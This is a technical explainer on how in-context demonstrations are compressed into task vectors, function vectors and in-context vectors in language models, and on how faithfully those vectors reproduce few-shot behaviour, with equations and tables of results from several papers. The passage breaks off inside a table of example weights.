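# What task and function vectors keep and lose from their source demonstrations

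## How demonstrations are turned into a vector, and what faithful means

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Each example, or demonstration, consists of an input and its output, and the query is the new input that the model must answer. A few-shot prompt contains a few demonstrations before the query, while a zero-shot prompt contains only the query. In 2023, three research groups found ways to compress demonstrations into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers computed from the model's internal activity. When they added such a vector to the model's activity on a new zero-shot prompt, the model often still did the task.

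Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) called their vector a task vector in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. (The term can also mean a direction in the space of a model's weights.) Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the function vector in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, and Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced the in-context vector in *In-Context Vectors*. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) presents the three as concurrent work. All three are extracted vectors, meaning their values come from the model's own activations.

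One reason to compress demonstrations is that a model given a few-shot prompt has to process every demonstration, or keep a stored record of it, whenever a query comes in. *Implicit In-context Learning* (2024) avoids this by turning each demonstration into a vector and averaging the results, and *LIVE* (2024) applies a related idea to questions about images. Hendel and colleagues wanted to know whether in-context learning works like ordinary machine learning, where a training set fixes the parameters of a function that then runs without the training set. Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, treat the vectors as a means of control, since adding one to a running model can shift its behaviour without retraining or extra text in the prompt. How much a vector must preserve depends on the aim. One that does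 only part of what the examples did can still be informative as a scientific probe, but it isn't an adequate replacement for them in a product.

### One prompt inside the model

Take the prompt "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:". A model that picks up the pattern continues with "bad". To get there it splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters that appears in both the Hendel and the Todd experiments. Every layer adds something to the vector at each token position, and this running total is the residual stream. At the last token, Todd and colleagues write the total after layer $\ell$ as

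$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $m_\ell$ is the output of a block that works on one position at a time, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the final colon can read from "cold" and "slow" and write the result into the colon's vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

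The final colon means very little by itself, and the zero-shot prompt "good:" ends on the same colon. Any information that the colon's vector holds in the few-shot run but not in the zero-shot run must therefore have come from the demonstrations, through the attention heads. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) accordingly treats the hidden state at the last separator (the value of the residual stream there after a given layer) as a summary of the entire context. That context includes the query, so the vector holds information about "good" as well as about antonyms, and anyone who wants only the task has to account for the query's information.

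### Task vectors: copy one hidden state

Hendel and colleagues deal with it by means of a dummy query. They write their prompts with arrows instead of colons, but the procedure carries over directly:

1. Run the model on the demonstrations followed by a query that nobody needs answered, such as "good:".
2. Copy the hidden state at the last token after some layer $L$. This copy is the task vector, $\theta$.
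3. Run the model on a new query alone, such as "tall:". At layer $L$, overwrite the hidden state of the last token with $\theta$ and let the remaining layers finish the computation.

Placing a vector in the residual stream of a new prompt is called injection, and here the vector replaces what was there. This erases any information about "tall" stored at the last token by the earlier layers, so the later layers must get it again from the word's own position. The second run doesn't include the demonstrations, so they can affect the answer only through $\theta$. Hendel and colleagues choose $L$ by trying the different layers and keeping the one with the best accuracy on a separate development set.

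The procedure splits in-context learning into two parts. Writing $S$ for the demonstrations, $x$ for the query and $T$ for the model, Hendel and colleagues propose that

$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

$\mathcal{A}$, which they call the learning algorithm, maps the demonstrations to $\theta$ without using the query. $f$, the rule application, maps the query to an answer and uses the demonstrations only through $\theta$. The model's architecture doesn't guarantee either kind of independence, because its heads can read every earlier token at every layer. The equation is therefore a hypothesis, and the dummy query and the second run are meant to test it.

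Later papers sometimes use the name "task vector" for a different procedure. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) defines its baseline task vector as the few-shot hidden state minus the zero-shot one. This vector is added to the new prompt's hidden state, whereas Hendel and colleagues overwrite that state with theirs.

### Function vectors: add up the heads that matter

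A hidden state contains everything that has reached the last token. Todd and colleagues look for a smaller part of it, the output of those attention heads that carry the task. They begin with 100 antonym prompts of ten demonstrations each and record what every head writes at the last token. For each head they take the mean over the prompts:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

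where $P_t$ is the set of prompts for task $t$. The method admits only prompts that the model answers correctly.

To find out which heads matter, Todd and colleagues need prompts on which the model lacks the task. They make them by shuffling the labels, so that the example above might become "hot: slow, fast: cold, good:". The format and the vocabulary survive while the rule connecting inputs to outputs is gone. (Some tasks remain guessable from wrong labels, as Todd and colleagues acknowledge.) They then run the model on a shuffled-label prompt $\tilde p$, replace the output of one head with that head's mean from the intact prompts, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ goes up. This is the head's causal indirect effect:

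$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

where $f(p)[y]$ is the probability of $y$ after prompt $p$. Suppose the model gives "bad" a probability of 0.10 after the shuffled prompt, and 0.16 once a certain head has its antonym output back. The effect of that head on that prompt is 0.06. Averaging over 25 shuffled prompts per task, and then over all tasks in the set $\mathcal{T}$, gives the average indirect effect:

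$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{25\,|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \; \sum_{k=1}^{25} \mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p_{t,k})$$

where $\tilde p_{t,k}$ is the $k$-th shuffled prompt for task $t$.

Todd and colleagues rank all heads by this number and keep the top few: 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, 100 of the 5,120 in the largest Llama 2 model. The function vector is the sum of the mean outputs of the chosen set $\mathcal{A}$ (a different $\mathcal{A}$ from Hendel's):

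$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The outputs of heads in different layers can be summed because all heads write to the same residual stream, and nearby layers use it in similar ways. Todd and colleagues inject the vector by adding it to the last token's hidden state at one layer about a third of the way up the model, $h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$. Addition preserves the information about the new query already in that hidden state.

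Every task uses the same set of heads, and only their mean outputs change, so a head that matters only for antonyms may not be selected. The procedure also depends, through $y$, on what the experimenter considers the correct answer. The mean is taken over many prompts with different demonstrations, which is why Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, describe most work on function vectors as "dataset-level". Such a vector describes a pool of prompts, and averaging tends to remove anything peculiar to one of them, whereas Hendel's procedure can produce a vector from a single prompt.

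Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026), in *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, see little consensus on how to define a function vector, and they change two steps of the method. They score all heads by tracing the answer back through the network in a single backward pass, whereas the indirect effect requires a separate run for every head. They also put each head's mean output back where it came from, instead of adding one sum at one layer. Their vectors come from written instructions such as "Find the antonym", not from demonstrations. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, give every head a weight and learn the weights by gradient descent. Yang, Cho and colleagues train the entire vector until the zero-shot model produces the correct labels. A vector trained this way may be very accurate, but it is poor evidence of what demonstrations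 leave in the model, because it is fitted to the labels rather than derived from few-shot activations.

### In-context vectors: find the common direction of change

Liu and colleagues work with pairs of texts, one on each side of the change they want. For a change of style, a pair might hold a rude sentence and a polite version of it. The model reads the two texts $x_i$ and $y_i$ separately. The recipe joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector for each text, $h(x_i)$ and $h(y_i)$, and takes the difference within each pair:

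$$\Delta_i = h(y_i) - h(x_i)$$

Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then reduces the differences $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_k$ to a single direction. That direction is the in-context vector. It has one segment $v_\ell$ for each layer, and injection adds every segment to its layer at every token position, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$ that the experimenter sets:

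$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \lambda v_\ell$$

In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) adapt the method to their own small models. They also rescale the hidden states after adding the vector, so that the addition does less damage to the model's other abilities.

The antonym prompt fits this scheme less naturally. In the plain version, "hot" would be one text and "cold" the other. For word tasks, Brumley and colleagues instead put the question "hot" in both texts, followed by "cold" in one and a random string of up to five words in the other. The difference then separates a right answer from an arbitrary one. The method doesn't include a test of whether the direction has any causal effect on answers, whereas function vectors are built using such a test. In-context vectors are closer to steering vectors, a broad class of vectors that researchers add to a model's activations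 to change its behaviour. Many steering vectors are the mean difference between two contrasting sets of texts.

### Two places where the task can go missing

Before any model is involved, a person with a task in mind writes examples of it. The extraction recipe then turns those examples into a vector. Either step can go wrong, and each needs a different remedy.

The antonym prompt shows how part of the intended task can be lost when someone writes the examples. The writer of "hot: cold" and "fast: slow" meant antonyms, but both examples also fit the rule "name the low end of the scale". For the query "good", both rules give "bad". For "small", the antonym is "large", but the low end is "small" itself. A vector that leads the model to answer "small" has not necessarily lost anything from the examples, since they never ruled that answer out. Better examples would fix this kind of loss, but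 a better extraction method would not. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* also distinguishes examples that clearly reveal the intended task from ambiguous ones.

Adding "short: tall" to the prompt rules out the low-end rule. If the model then answers "large" with the demonstrations in the prompt, but "small" with the vector extracted from them, the loss lies between the examples and the vector. The model used the information in the prompt, but extraction or injection failed to preserve it. The two losses can look identical, because in both cases the person wanted "large" and got "small". Only a run with the demonstrations in the prompt can distinguish them.

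### Faithfulness

That comparison supplies the definition. Faithfulness is the degree to which injection makes the model answer new inputs as the demonstrations would have, including where plausible alternative tasks give different answers. The standard is the same model with the demonstrations in its prompt. If the demonstrations lead the model to a wrong answer, a faithful vector leads it to the same wrong answer. (Pham and colleagues use "faithful" in another sense, for an intervention that stays close to the model's own computation.)

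*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) sets a related target, that the vector should approximate the difference between the few-shot and zero-shot hidden states. That difference depends on the query, whereas each of the 2023 methods produces one vector for all queries.

Most experiments use a looser test than this definition requires. Yang, Cho and colleagues describe the usual test as whether the model, with the vector injected, reaches few-shot accuracy on zero-shot queries. Yang, Lin and colleagues formalise a similar criterion, that performance with the vector should be close to few-shot performance and above zero-shot performance. However, the model can reach the same accuracy while getting different queries right. If it answers 80 of 100 queries correctly with demonstrations and 80 with the vector, it may answer as few as 60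 correctly in both cases. Todd and colleagues come closer to the definition in their main experiments, where they keep only test queries that the model answers correctly from ten demonstrations. On those queries, accuracy equals agreement with the few-shot model. But the filter also removes every query that the model gets wrong with demonstrations, so these experiments cannot show whether the vector reproduces those errors.

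*The Imposters Among Us*, a study of function vectors posted online, names three checks that researchers commonly rely on and notes that none of them establishes which task a vector carries. One is whether the model can do the task from examples. Extracting a useful vector requires this, but the check tests only the model, not the vector. Another is stability, which researchers measure by extracting a vector from each half of their prompts and comparing the two directions, usually by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when they coincide. A method that picks up "name the low end" every time would pass this check perfectly, whether or not that was the task demonstrated.

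A vector that carries the wrong rule can also pass the remaining check, whether injection raises accuracy, even though this check seems much closer to faithfulness. Suppose a test list for antonyms contains equal numbers of words from the high and low ends of their scales, and the zero-shot model gets almost none of them right. A vector that carries the low-end rule produces the correct antonym for every high-end word and for no low-end word, so accuracy rises from near zero to about half. Judged by average accuracy, it looks like an antonym vector of middling strength. Scoring the low-end words separately would reveal the difference, but an experimenter would have no reason to do that without first thinking of the rival rule.

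## Single-word tasks: how much few-shot accuracy a vector recovers

Most tests of extracted vectors use tasks with one-word answers, which a program can mark right or wrong. Todd and colleagues assembled more than 40 simple tasks and concentrated on six: giving antonyms, capitalising words, naming countries' capitals, translating English into French, putting verbs into the past tense and making nouns plural. They added each task's function vector at the last token of zero-shot prompts. This raised GPT-J's average accuracy across the six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of Llama 2 70B, the largest model in the experiment, from 8.2% to 83.8%.

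Since Todd and colleagues kept only queries that the same model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, few-shot accuracy on this test is 100% by construction. That makes it easy to work out how much of the benefit of the demonstrations the vector recovers:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{a_{\text{vector}} - a_{\text{zero-shot}}}{a_{\text{few-shot}} - a_{\text{zero-shot}}}$$

where $a$ stands for accuracy. For GPT-J the share is 52.0 / 94.5, or about 55%. For Llama 2 70B it is 75.6 / 91.8, or about 82%. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, recovers 54%, so more than tripling the size of GPT-J brought no improvement. Llama 2 70B is larger again, but it also saw about 2 trillion tokens in training, against less than half a trillion for each of the other two, and its better result could come from either difference.

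The same vectors do much better when the prompt contains demonstrations with shuffled labels. Adding the vector then raises GPT-J's accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8% and Llama 2 70B's from 52.3% to 96.5%, closing 85% and 93% of the gap. Unlike a zero-shot prompt, a shuffled one still shows the form of the answer (a French word, say, or a plural noun), so the vector's zero-shot failures are probably due in part to missing that form rather than the rule. The comparison is imperfect, though, because accuracy is already high before the vector is added.

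Hendel and colleagues tested task vectors on 18 tasks, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet, picking the first item of a list, translating a French word and naming a country's capital. They used seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters and allowed only single-token answers. With task vectors, the models kept around 80 to 90% of their few-shot accuracy, while the zero-shot baseline reached 10 to 20%. Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, reran the 18 tasks on five models and found similar results. Accuracy was 75.8% with the task vector, 90.8% with fifteen demonstrations and 12.5% with none, so the vector recovered about 81% of the gain from demonstrations.

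Accuracy depends heavily on how the vector is inserted into the model. Todd and colleagues also took the average hidden state at the last token, which is close to what Hendel and colleagues extract, and added it to GPT-J's existing state. Accuracy was only 9.5% with layer 9 fixed for all six tasks, and 24.3% on antonyms alone at layer 12. Hendel and colleagues instead overwrite the state and search for the best layer, so a low score with one method is weak evidence about how much task information the hidden state contains.

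Hendel and colleagues also tested whether the model's later layers still use demonstrations that are in the prompt. They left demonstrations of one task in the prompt and injected the vector for another task at the last token. When the demonstrations were present-to-past examples and the vector was for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, it performed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. The later layers evidently rely mostly on the state at the last token, which helps explain why so much accuracy remains without the demonstrations.

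### More than a list of likely answers

A vector could score well on these tasks without holding a rule. If it only made city names more likely, the model might complete "France:" with "Paris" from its own knowledge. One way to check whether a vector promotes a list of words like this is to decode it, by passing it through the step that normally turns the last hidden state into token probabilities.

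Todd and colleagues found that most function vectors decode to words like the task's outputs. The plural vector gives "cards", "stocks" and "helmets", and the capital vector gives "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". Among the exceptions, the antonym vector gives words about reversal, such as "counterpart" and "negate", and the French vector gives nonsense. Hendel and colleagues decoded task vectors in a 13-billion-parameter model and sometimes found descriptions of the task itself. The top ten tokens for the French-to-English vector included "English" and "equivalent", neither of which had appeared in the prompt.

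To see whether the words are all that matters, Todd and colleagues tried to rebuild each vector from them. Let $D(v)$ be the token probabilities that vector $v$ decodes to, and $Q_k$ the same probabilities cut down to the $k$ likeliest tokens. They searched for the vector whose decoding best matches $Q_k$,

$$\hat v_k = \arg\min_v \; \mathrm{CE}\big(Q_k, D(v)\big)$$

where CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of mismatch between two distributions. They then injected $\hat v_k$ into zero-shot prompts in place of the original.

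| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The rebuilt vectors decode to almost exactly the right hundred words, yet four of the six leave the model at or near its zero-shot accuracy. The original vectors must therefore contain something that their top words do not express. Capitals are the exception, plausibly because a country has only one capital, so a model already steered toward naming a city hardly needs a rule to choose the right one. The results for capitals also vary a great deal between runs, which may be why the version rebuilt from all tokens does worse than the one rebuilt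 from a hundred. Even the vectors matched to the entire vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens fall short of the originals on every task.

The choice of layer supports the same conclusion, because Todd and colleagues found that accuracy falls sharply when the vector is added at late layers. A vector that only raised the probability of certain words should work at least as well near the output, where little can interfere with it, so they concluded that function vectors trigger computations in later layers.

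### Is there room in one vector?

The remaining accuracy could be missing because the recipe overlooks information that a better recipe would find, or because a single vector is too small to hold what the demonstrations supply. We can test the second explanation by searching for the best possible vector of the same size, without requiring it to come from demonstrations.

Yang, Cho and colleagues carried out this search. They freeze the model, add a vector $\theta$ to the last token's hidden state at one layer, and adjust $\theta$ by gradient descent so as to minimise

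$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

where $x$ is a zero-shot query and $y$ its correct answer. They call the result a Learned Task Vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, with injection at the middle layer, it reaches 83.5% on average over seven datasets. The vector extracted from hidden states reaches 37.8% and the function vector 37.3%, while eight demonstrations in the prompt give slightly under 80%. Three of the datasets are word tasks like those above, and the other four ask the model to classify questions, reviews or pairs of sentences.

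One vector of a few thousand numbers is therefore enough to match few-shot accuracy on these tasks. The extracted vectors fall furthest behind the trained vector at late layers, but the trained vector was ahead at every layer that Yang, Cho and colleagues tried. The extracted vectors' shortfall on these seven datasets is therefore not due to a single vector being too small to hold the necessary information.

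This does not extend to every task. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina tested Llama 3 8B on 3,096 tasks, each with 30 examples. They found that the success of task vectors varied strongly with the type of task, and that complex tasks relied on several vectors, one for each part.

### Better use of the attention heads

Some methods fall between plain extraction and full training. They keep activations from few-shot prompts but improve how those activations are then used. Saglam and colleagues learn a weight for each head, partly to avoid picking layers by hand for every new model. They report that earlier methods break down on numerical tasks, where accuracy drops as soon as the prompt is slightly longer than those in training. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham and colleagues change two possible sources of loss in the original method, the choice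 of heads and the sum at a single layer.

How much such changes can achieve is clearest from SITE, a 2026 method by Park and colleagues. It averages activations over 50 prompts of ten demonstrations each, then learns which attention heads should receive them and how strongly. Ding and colleagues included it when they reran Hendel's tasks:

| Condition, averaged over five models | Accuracy | Recovered share |
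|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 12.5% | 0% |
| Function vector | 48.2% | 46% |
| One demonstration in the prompt | 64.3% | 66% |
| Task vector | 75.8% | 81% |
| Five demonstrations in the prompt | 86.8% | 95% |
| Fifteen demonstrations in the prompt | 90.8% | 100% |
| SITE | 91.0% | 100% |
| Two trained vectors | 91.5% | 101% |

SITE closes the whole gap using values from few-shot activations. Those activations must therefore contain enough information to match the accuracy of fifteen demonstrations, and the original function vector leaves much of it unused. However, SITE edits heads in every layer, so a single extracted vector might not do as well. SITE also needs correct answers to learn its settings.

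The task vector's average accuracy of 75.8% falls between that of one demonstration (64.3%) and five. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proposes that a task vector acts like a single demonstration distilled from the ones in the prompt. The result fits this proposal only if the distilled demonstration is better than an ordinary one.

### Two vectors at the input

The last row of the table shows STAVE, a method from Ding and colleagues. It skips extraction and works at the input embeddings, the vectors the model turns tokens into before the first layer. A change there can influence every later layer, and researchers don't have to search for a good place to inject it.

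The method uses two vectors. A readout vector goes to the final token of the prompt and to any words that introduce the answer, such as "Answer:". A context vector goes to the remaining tokens, mainly those of the query. If $N_r$ and $N_c$ are the numbers of tokens in the two groups, the new embeddings are

$$\tilde e_t = e_t + \frac{v_r}{\sqrt{N_r}} \quad\text{or}\quad \tilde e_t = e_t + \frac{v_c}{\sqrt{N_c}}$$

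depending on the group to which token $t$ belongs. The square roots keep the total size of the change constant however long the prompt is.

A single vector shared by all tokens has two problems here. Most of the change falls on the query, and very little reaches the few tokens that produce the answer, where it would help most. The two groups of tokens also need changes in almost unrelated directions. Ding and colleagues measured how much these directions differed for each task and model before training. After training, two vectors beat one shared vector by 43.7 points in the third of cases where the directions differed most, and by 27.5 points in the third where they differed least. Yang, Cho and colleagues did well with one vector because they placed it on a single token. How much one vector can do evidently depends on where it is added to the model as well as on its size.

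Training uses the correct answers, on prompts with and without demonstrations. In a comparison of training methods on Hendel's tasks, dropping the prompts with demonstrations lowered accuracy only from 92.1% to 91.5%, while dropping the prompts without them lowered it to 79.7%.

Ding and colleagues argue that their vectors mainly draw out answers that the model already holds. Their evidence comes from Idefics2, a model that answers questions about images. Before they added any vector, the first token of the correct answer often ranked highest among the task's possible answers, but the model almost never produced it because a token outside that set ranked higher. Adding the readout vector alone was enough to make the model answer. Adding the context vector alone improved the correct token's ranking but rarely changed the output.

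If the same holds for text, much of the rise from 5.5% or 12.5% comes from telling the model what sort of answer to give. Todd's results with shuffled labels also suggest this, since GPT-J did far better when the prompt showed what answers look like.

### Matching the probabilities that demonstrations produce

So far the yardstick has been accuracy. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* starts from the model's probabilities instead. For each query it compares the distribution over the next token with demonstrations in the prompt, $P_{\text{icl}}$, to the distribution with the vector injected, $P_{\text{tv}}$:

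$$d_{\text{NTP}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{icl}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{tv}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. Suppose that a model with demonstrations assigns a 90% chance to a film review being positive. One vector leads it to assign 85%, and another 55%. Both vectors produce the answer "positive", so their accuracy is the same, but the divergence is about 0.01 for the first and 0.29 for the second. Computing it doesn't require correct answers, because the reference is the few-shot model's distribution.

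This is close to the definition of faithfulness, except that the calculation includes only the permitted labels, such as "positive" and "negative", and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. If the injected vector made the model more likely to output something else, the measure would not detect it.

In tests of four extraction methods on two models and four datasets, lower divergence went with higher accuracy, and most of the correlations were above 0.6 in absolute value. A vector could still rank well on one measure and poorly on the other.

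The paper then builds a method around the criterion. Minimising the divergence directly would require gradual training, so the method instead minimises the squared distance between hidden states at the last layer. (The square root of this distance, times a constant, sets an upper limit on the divergence.) Let $h_{\text{zs}}$ be the final hidden state for a query alone and $h_{\text{icl}}$ the one with demonstrations. A matrix $W$ then estimates the difference between them:

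$$h_{\text{icl}} - h_{\text{zs}} \approx W h_{\text{zs}}$$

Finding $W$ takes one run with demonstrations and one without for each of 256 unlabelled queries. With the zero-shot states as columns of a matrix $H$ and the differences as columns of $Y$, the solution is

$$W = Y H^{\top}\big(H H^{\top} + \lambda I\big)^{-1}$$

This is ridge regression, in which $\lambda$ keeps the entries of $W$ from growing too large. For a new query, the model computes $h_{\text{zs}}$ and adds $W h_{\text{zs}}$. The paper calls this a Linear Task Vector (LTV). It is quite different from the Learned Task Vector, which has the same abbreviation.

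Llama 3.1 8B reaches 63.5% accuracy on eight classification datasets without demonstrations and 82.7% with 30. The function vector reaches 66.8% (17% of the gap recovered), the task vector 70.8% (38%) and the Linear Task Vector 75.5% (62%). Across five models, the Linear Task Vector recovers between 61% and 85% of the gap. Its headline improvement of 9.2 points over earlier methods comes from Llama 2 13B alone. On Llama 3.1 8B, it leads the next-best method by 4.7 points, or by 2.9 when all methods use the same 256 queries.

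The function vector recovers 17%, far less than the 46% it recovers on Hendel's tasks. One reason may be that the comparison uses ten heads in every model, whereas Todd and colleagues used 20 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 50 for the 13-billion one. The scoring rule also matters. It limits the model to the permitted labels, so a vector can't raise the score by supplying the form of the answer. It can do so only by helping the model choose the right label, which extracted vectors apparently do less well.

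The paper also tested a fixed vector $c$, the average of $h_{\text{icl}} - h_{\text{zs}}$, added at the very end of the model. It reached only 55.7%, which is worse than using no vector, and the paper concludes that the correction has to depend on the query. That conclusion does not extend to middle layers, where Yang, Cho and colleagues found fixed vectors that work well. Later layers can combine a middle-layer vector with the query, whereas a fixed vector added at the end can only shift each label's score by an amount that is the same for every input.

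The Linear Task Vector's flexibility requires storing far more for each task than any of the 2023 vectors does. $W$ has about 17 million entries in a model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers. More complicated mappings improved accuracy further, up to 79.4% with a 16-layer network. Recovery was much weaker on longer outputs. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, demonstrations raised accuracy from 22.3% to 49.7%, while the best version of the method reached 28.6%.

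### Learned from the demonstrations, or from the answers

The methods with the highest scores use more data than the demonstrations. In the rerun of Hendel's tasks, the two trained vectors were fitted on up to 256 labelled queries per task, with another 64 used to choose settings, while the few-shot prompt contained fifteen examples. As with Learned Task Vectors, it is therefore unclear whether these vectors represent the demonstrations at all, or whether the model has learned the task again through gradient descent.

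Yang, Cho and colleagues see their vectors as capturing the essence of in-context learning. Using film reviews, they measured across layers how strongly the hidden state pointed towards the label words and how well it separated the correct label from the wrong one. Injecting the trained vector moved both measures towards their few-shot values. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because both measures concern the labels, and any vector that leads to correct answers must eventually improve them.

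Their other experiments suggest that the vectors carry a lot of information about the labels and perhaps not much about the task. They trained a vector on SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and injected it for different tasks. Accuracy was close to zero on all of them except RTE, where the model answers the same kind of question with the same labels, "true" and "false". Accuracy on RTE was 46.2%, about the same as random guessing between the two labels. The vector seems to have given the model the two possible answers but nothing that helped it choose between them.

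Yang, Cho and colleagues' analysis of how a model gets from the vector to an answer fits this reading. They approximated the effect of all the intervening layers with a single matrix, which they split into a rotation and a stretch. A vector injected in an early layer decodes to unrelated tokens, and the rotation turns it towards words related to the task. A vector injected in a late layer already points towards those words, and the model mainly changes its length. Much of the effect passes through the attention heads. Switching off the 10% of heads that mattered most reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number at random.

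Trained vectors also improve on the demonstrations, which a faithful copy should not do. Adding a Learned Task Vector to a prompt that already contains eight demonstrations raises accuracy from just under 80% to 84.6%, while adding either kind of extracted vector lowers it, to 56.1% for one and 74.8% for the other. The gain is useful in applications, but it must come from the labels used in training, because the demonstrations were already in the prompt.

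The Linear Task Vector more plausibly represents the demonstrations, because it is fitted to the few-shot hidden state and never uses a correct answer. An experiment that fitted a version of the method to the few-shot behaviour of Qwen 2.5 72B and applied it to the 7-billion-parameter model of the same family supports this. The smaller model's average rose from 73.6% with its own vector to 80.0%. But the method also copied the larger model's weakness on TREC, a set of questions to sort by type, where the larger model does markedly worse than the smaller one when both have demonstrations. The smaller model's score on TREC fell from 84.3% to 71.2%.

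A vector can be trained to imitate the same model with demonstrations in its prompt, rather than to give correct answers. MimIC, one of the methods for image models in Ding and colleagues' comparison, is trained partly this way, with four demonstrations. A vector trained solely by imitation would get information about the right answers only through the demonstrations, so its errors would help show what it keeps and loses from them.

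Average accuracy can't distinguish vectors that stand in for the demonstrations from vectors that have learned the task anew. On Hendel's 18 tasks, the model gets 9.2% of answers wrong with fifteen demonstrations and 8.5% with the two trained vectors. Vectors that stand in for the demonstrations should mostly produce the same wrong answers to the same queries, while vectors that have learned the task anew should correct many of the few-shot model's mistakes and introduce others.

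## Prompts with ambiguous or conflicting examples

The accuracy tests above mostly used clean examples of a single task. Examples collected in practice are often messier, since some fit several rules and a few may follow a different rule from the rest. What a vector keeps from such a prompt depends on how much each example contributes to the vector. Wang and colleagues, in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured those contributions in six models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

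### A weighted sum of single-example vectors

Wang and colleagues compute a separate function vector for each prompt instead of averaging over many. To find what one example adds, they mask the model's attention so that the last token can read only example $i$ and the query. The heads chosen for the function vector then produce a vector for that example, $v_i$. After doing this for all $n$ examples, they look for weights $w_i$ that rebuild the vector of the whole prompt:

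$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The weights come from a linear regression that fits a single set to a whole batch of prompts. The weight $w_3$ must therefore suit the third example of every prompt in the batch, which makes a good fit harder than if each prompt had its own weights. The attention mechanism doesn't guarantee a good fit either. A head divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens it can attend to, so hiding some examples changes how much attention the others get.

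In Gemma 2 2B, the rebuilt vectors had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the originals. The mean $R^2$, the proportion of the originals' variation that the sum explains, was at least 0.875. As a control, Wang and colleagues repeated the regression with single-example vectors from the wrong prompts. The cosine similarity was still often 0.80 to 0.85, with an $R^2$ of 0.70 to 0.80. Much of a function vector is evidently common to all prompts for a task, and the rest depends on the particular examples.

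Vectors rebuilt for prompts with three or five examples also kept most of the original vectors' accuracy when injected into zero-shot queries. In a smaller check with 20-example prompts, on two tasks and two models, they reached 82% to 112% of the original accuracy. The rebuilt vectors that reached 112% were the least similar to their originals (cosine similarity 0.846), so similarity in direction is only a rough guide to a vector's effect.

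A single-example vector also carries information from the examples before it. The fourth example's tokens, for instance, have already attended to the first three when the last token attends to them. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested each model with all attention links between examples cut and the links into the last token kept. The weighted sum still fits, but with different weights.

### Two ambiguous examples and one clear one

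The antonym prompt shows why the weights matter. In "hot: cold, fast: slow, short: tall, small:", only "short: tall" separates the antonym rule from the low-end rule. Suppose that each single-example vector has just two coordinates, the first for support for the antonym rule and the second for support for the low-end rule:

$$v_1 = v_2 = (0.5,\ 0.5), \qquad v_3 = (1,\ 0)$$

With equal weights, the vector of the whole prompt is

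$$\tfrac13 v_1 + \tfrac13 v_2 + \tfrac13 v_3 \approx (0.67,\ 0.33)$$

and if attention shifts to the clear example, it becomes

$$0.2\,v_1 + 0.2\,v_2 + 0.6\,v_3 = (0.8,\ 0.2)$$

The antonym rule now leads by four to one instead of two to one. If it takes a lead of three to one to overcome the model's tendency to repeat its input, the vector with equal weights produces "small" and the one with unequal weights produces "large", even though both are built from the same examples.

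Wang and colleagues built five sets of real prompts along these lines. In one, the task is to put verbs into the past tense. The example "let: let" is ambiguous because it also fits copying the input, while "make: made" is clear. In another, the task is to translate words into French, so "menu: menu" is ambiguous and "soldier: soldat" is clear. About two-thirds of the examples in each prompt are ambiguous (two when there are three examples, seven when there are ten).

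In the past-tense prompts, the regression gives the following weights for Gemma 2 2B with five examples:

| Position | Type of example | Links between examples cut | Intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ambiguous | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 2 | Clear | 0.21 | 0.39 |
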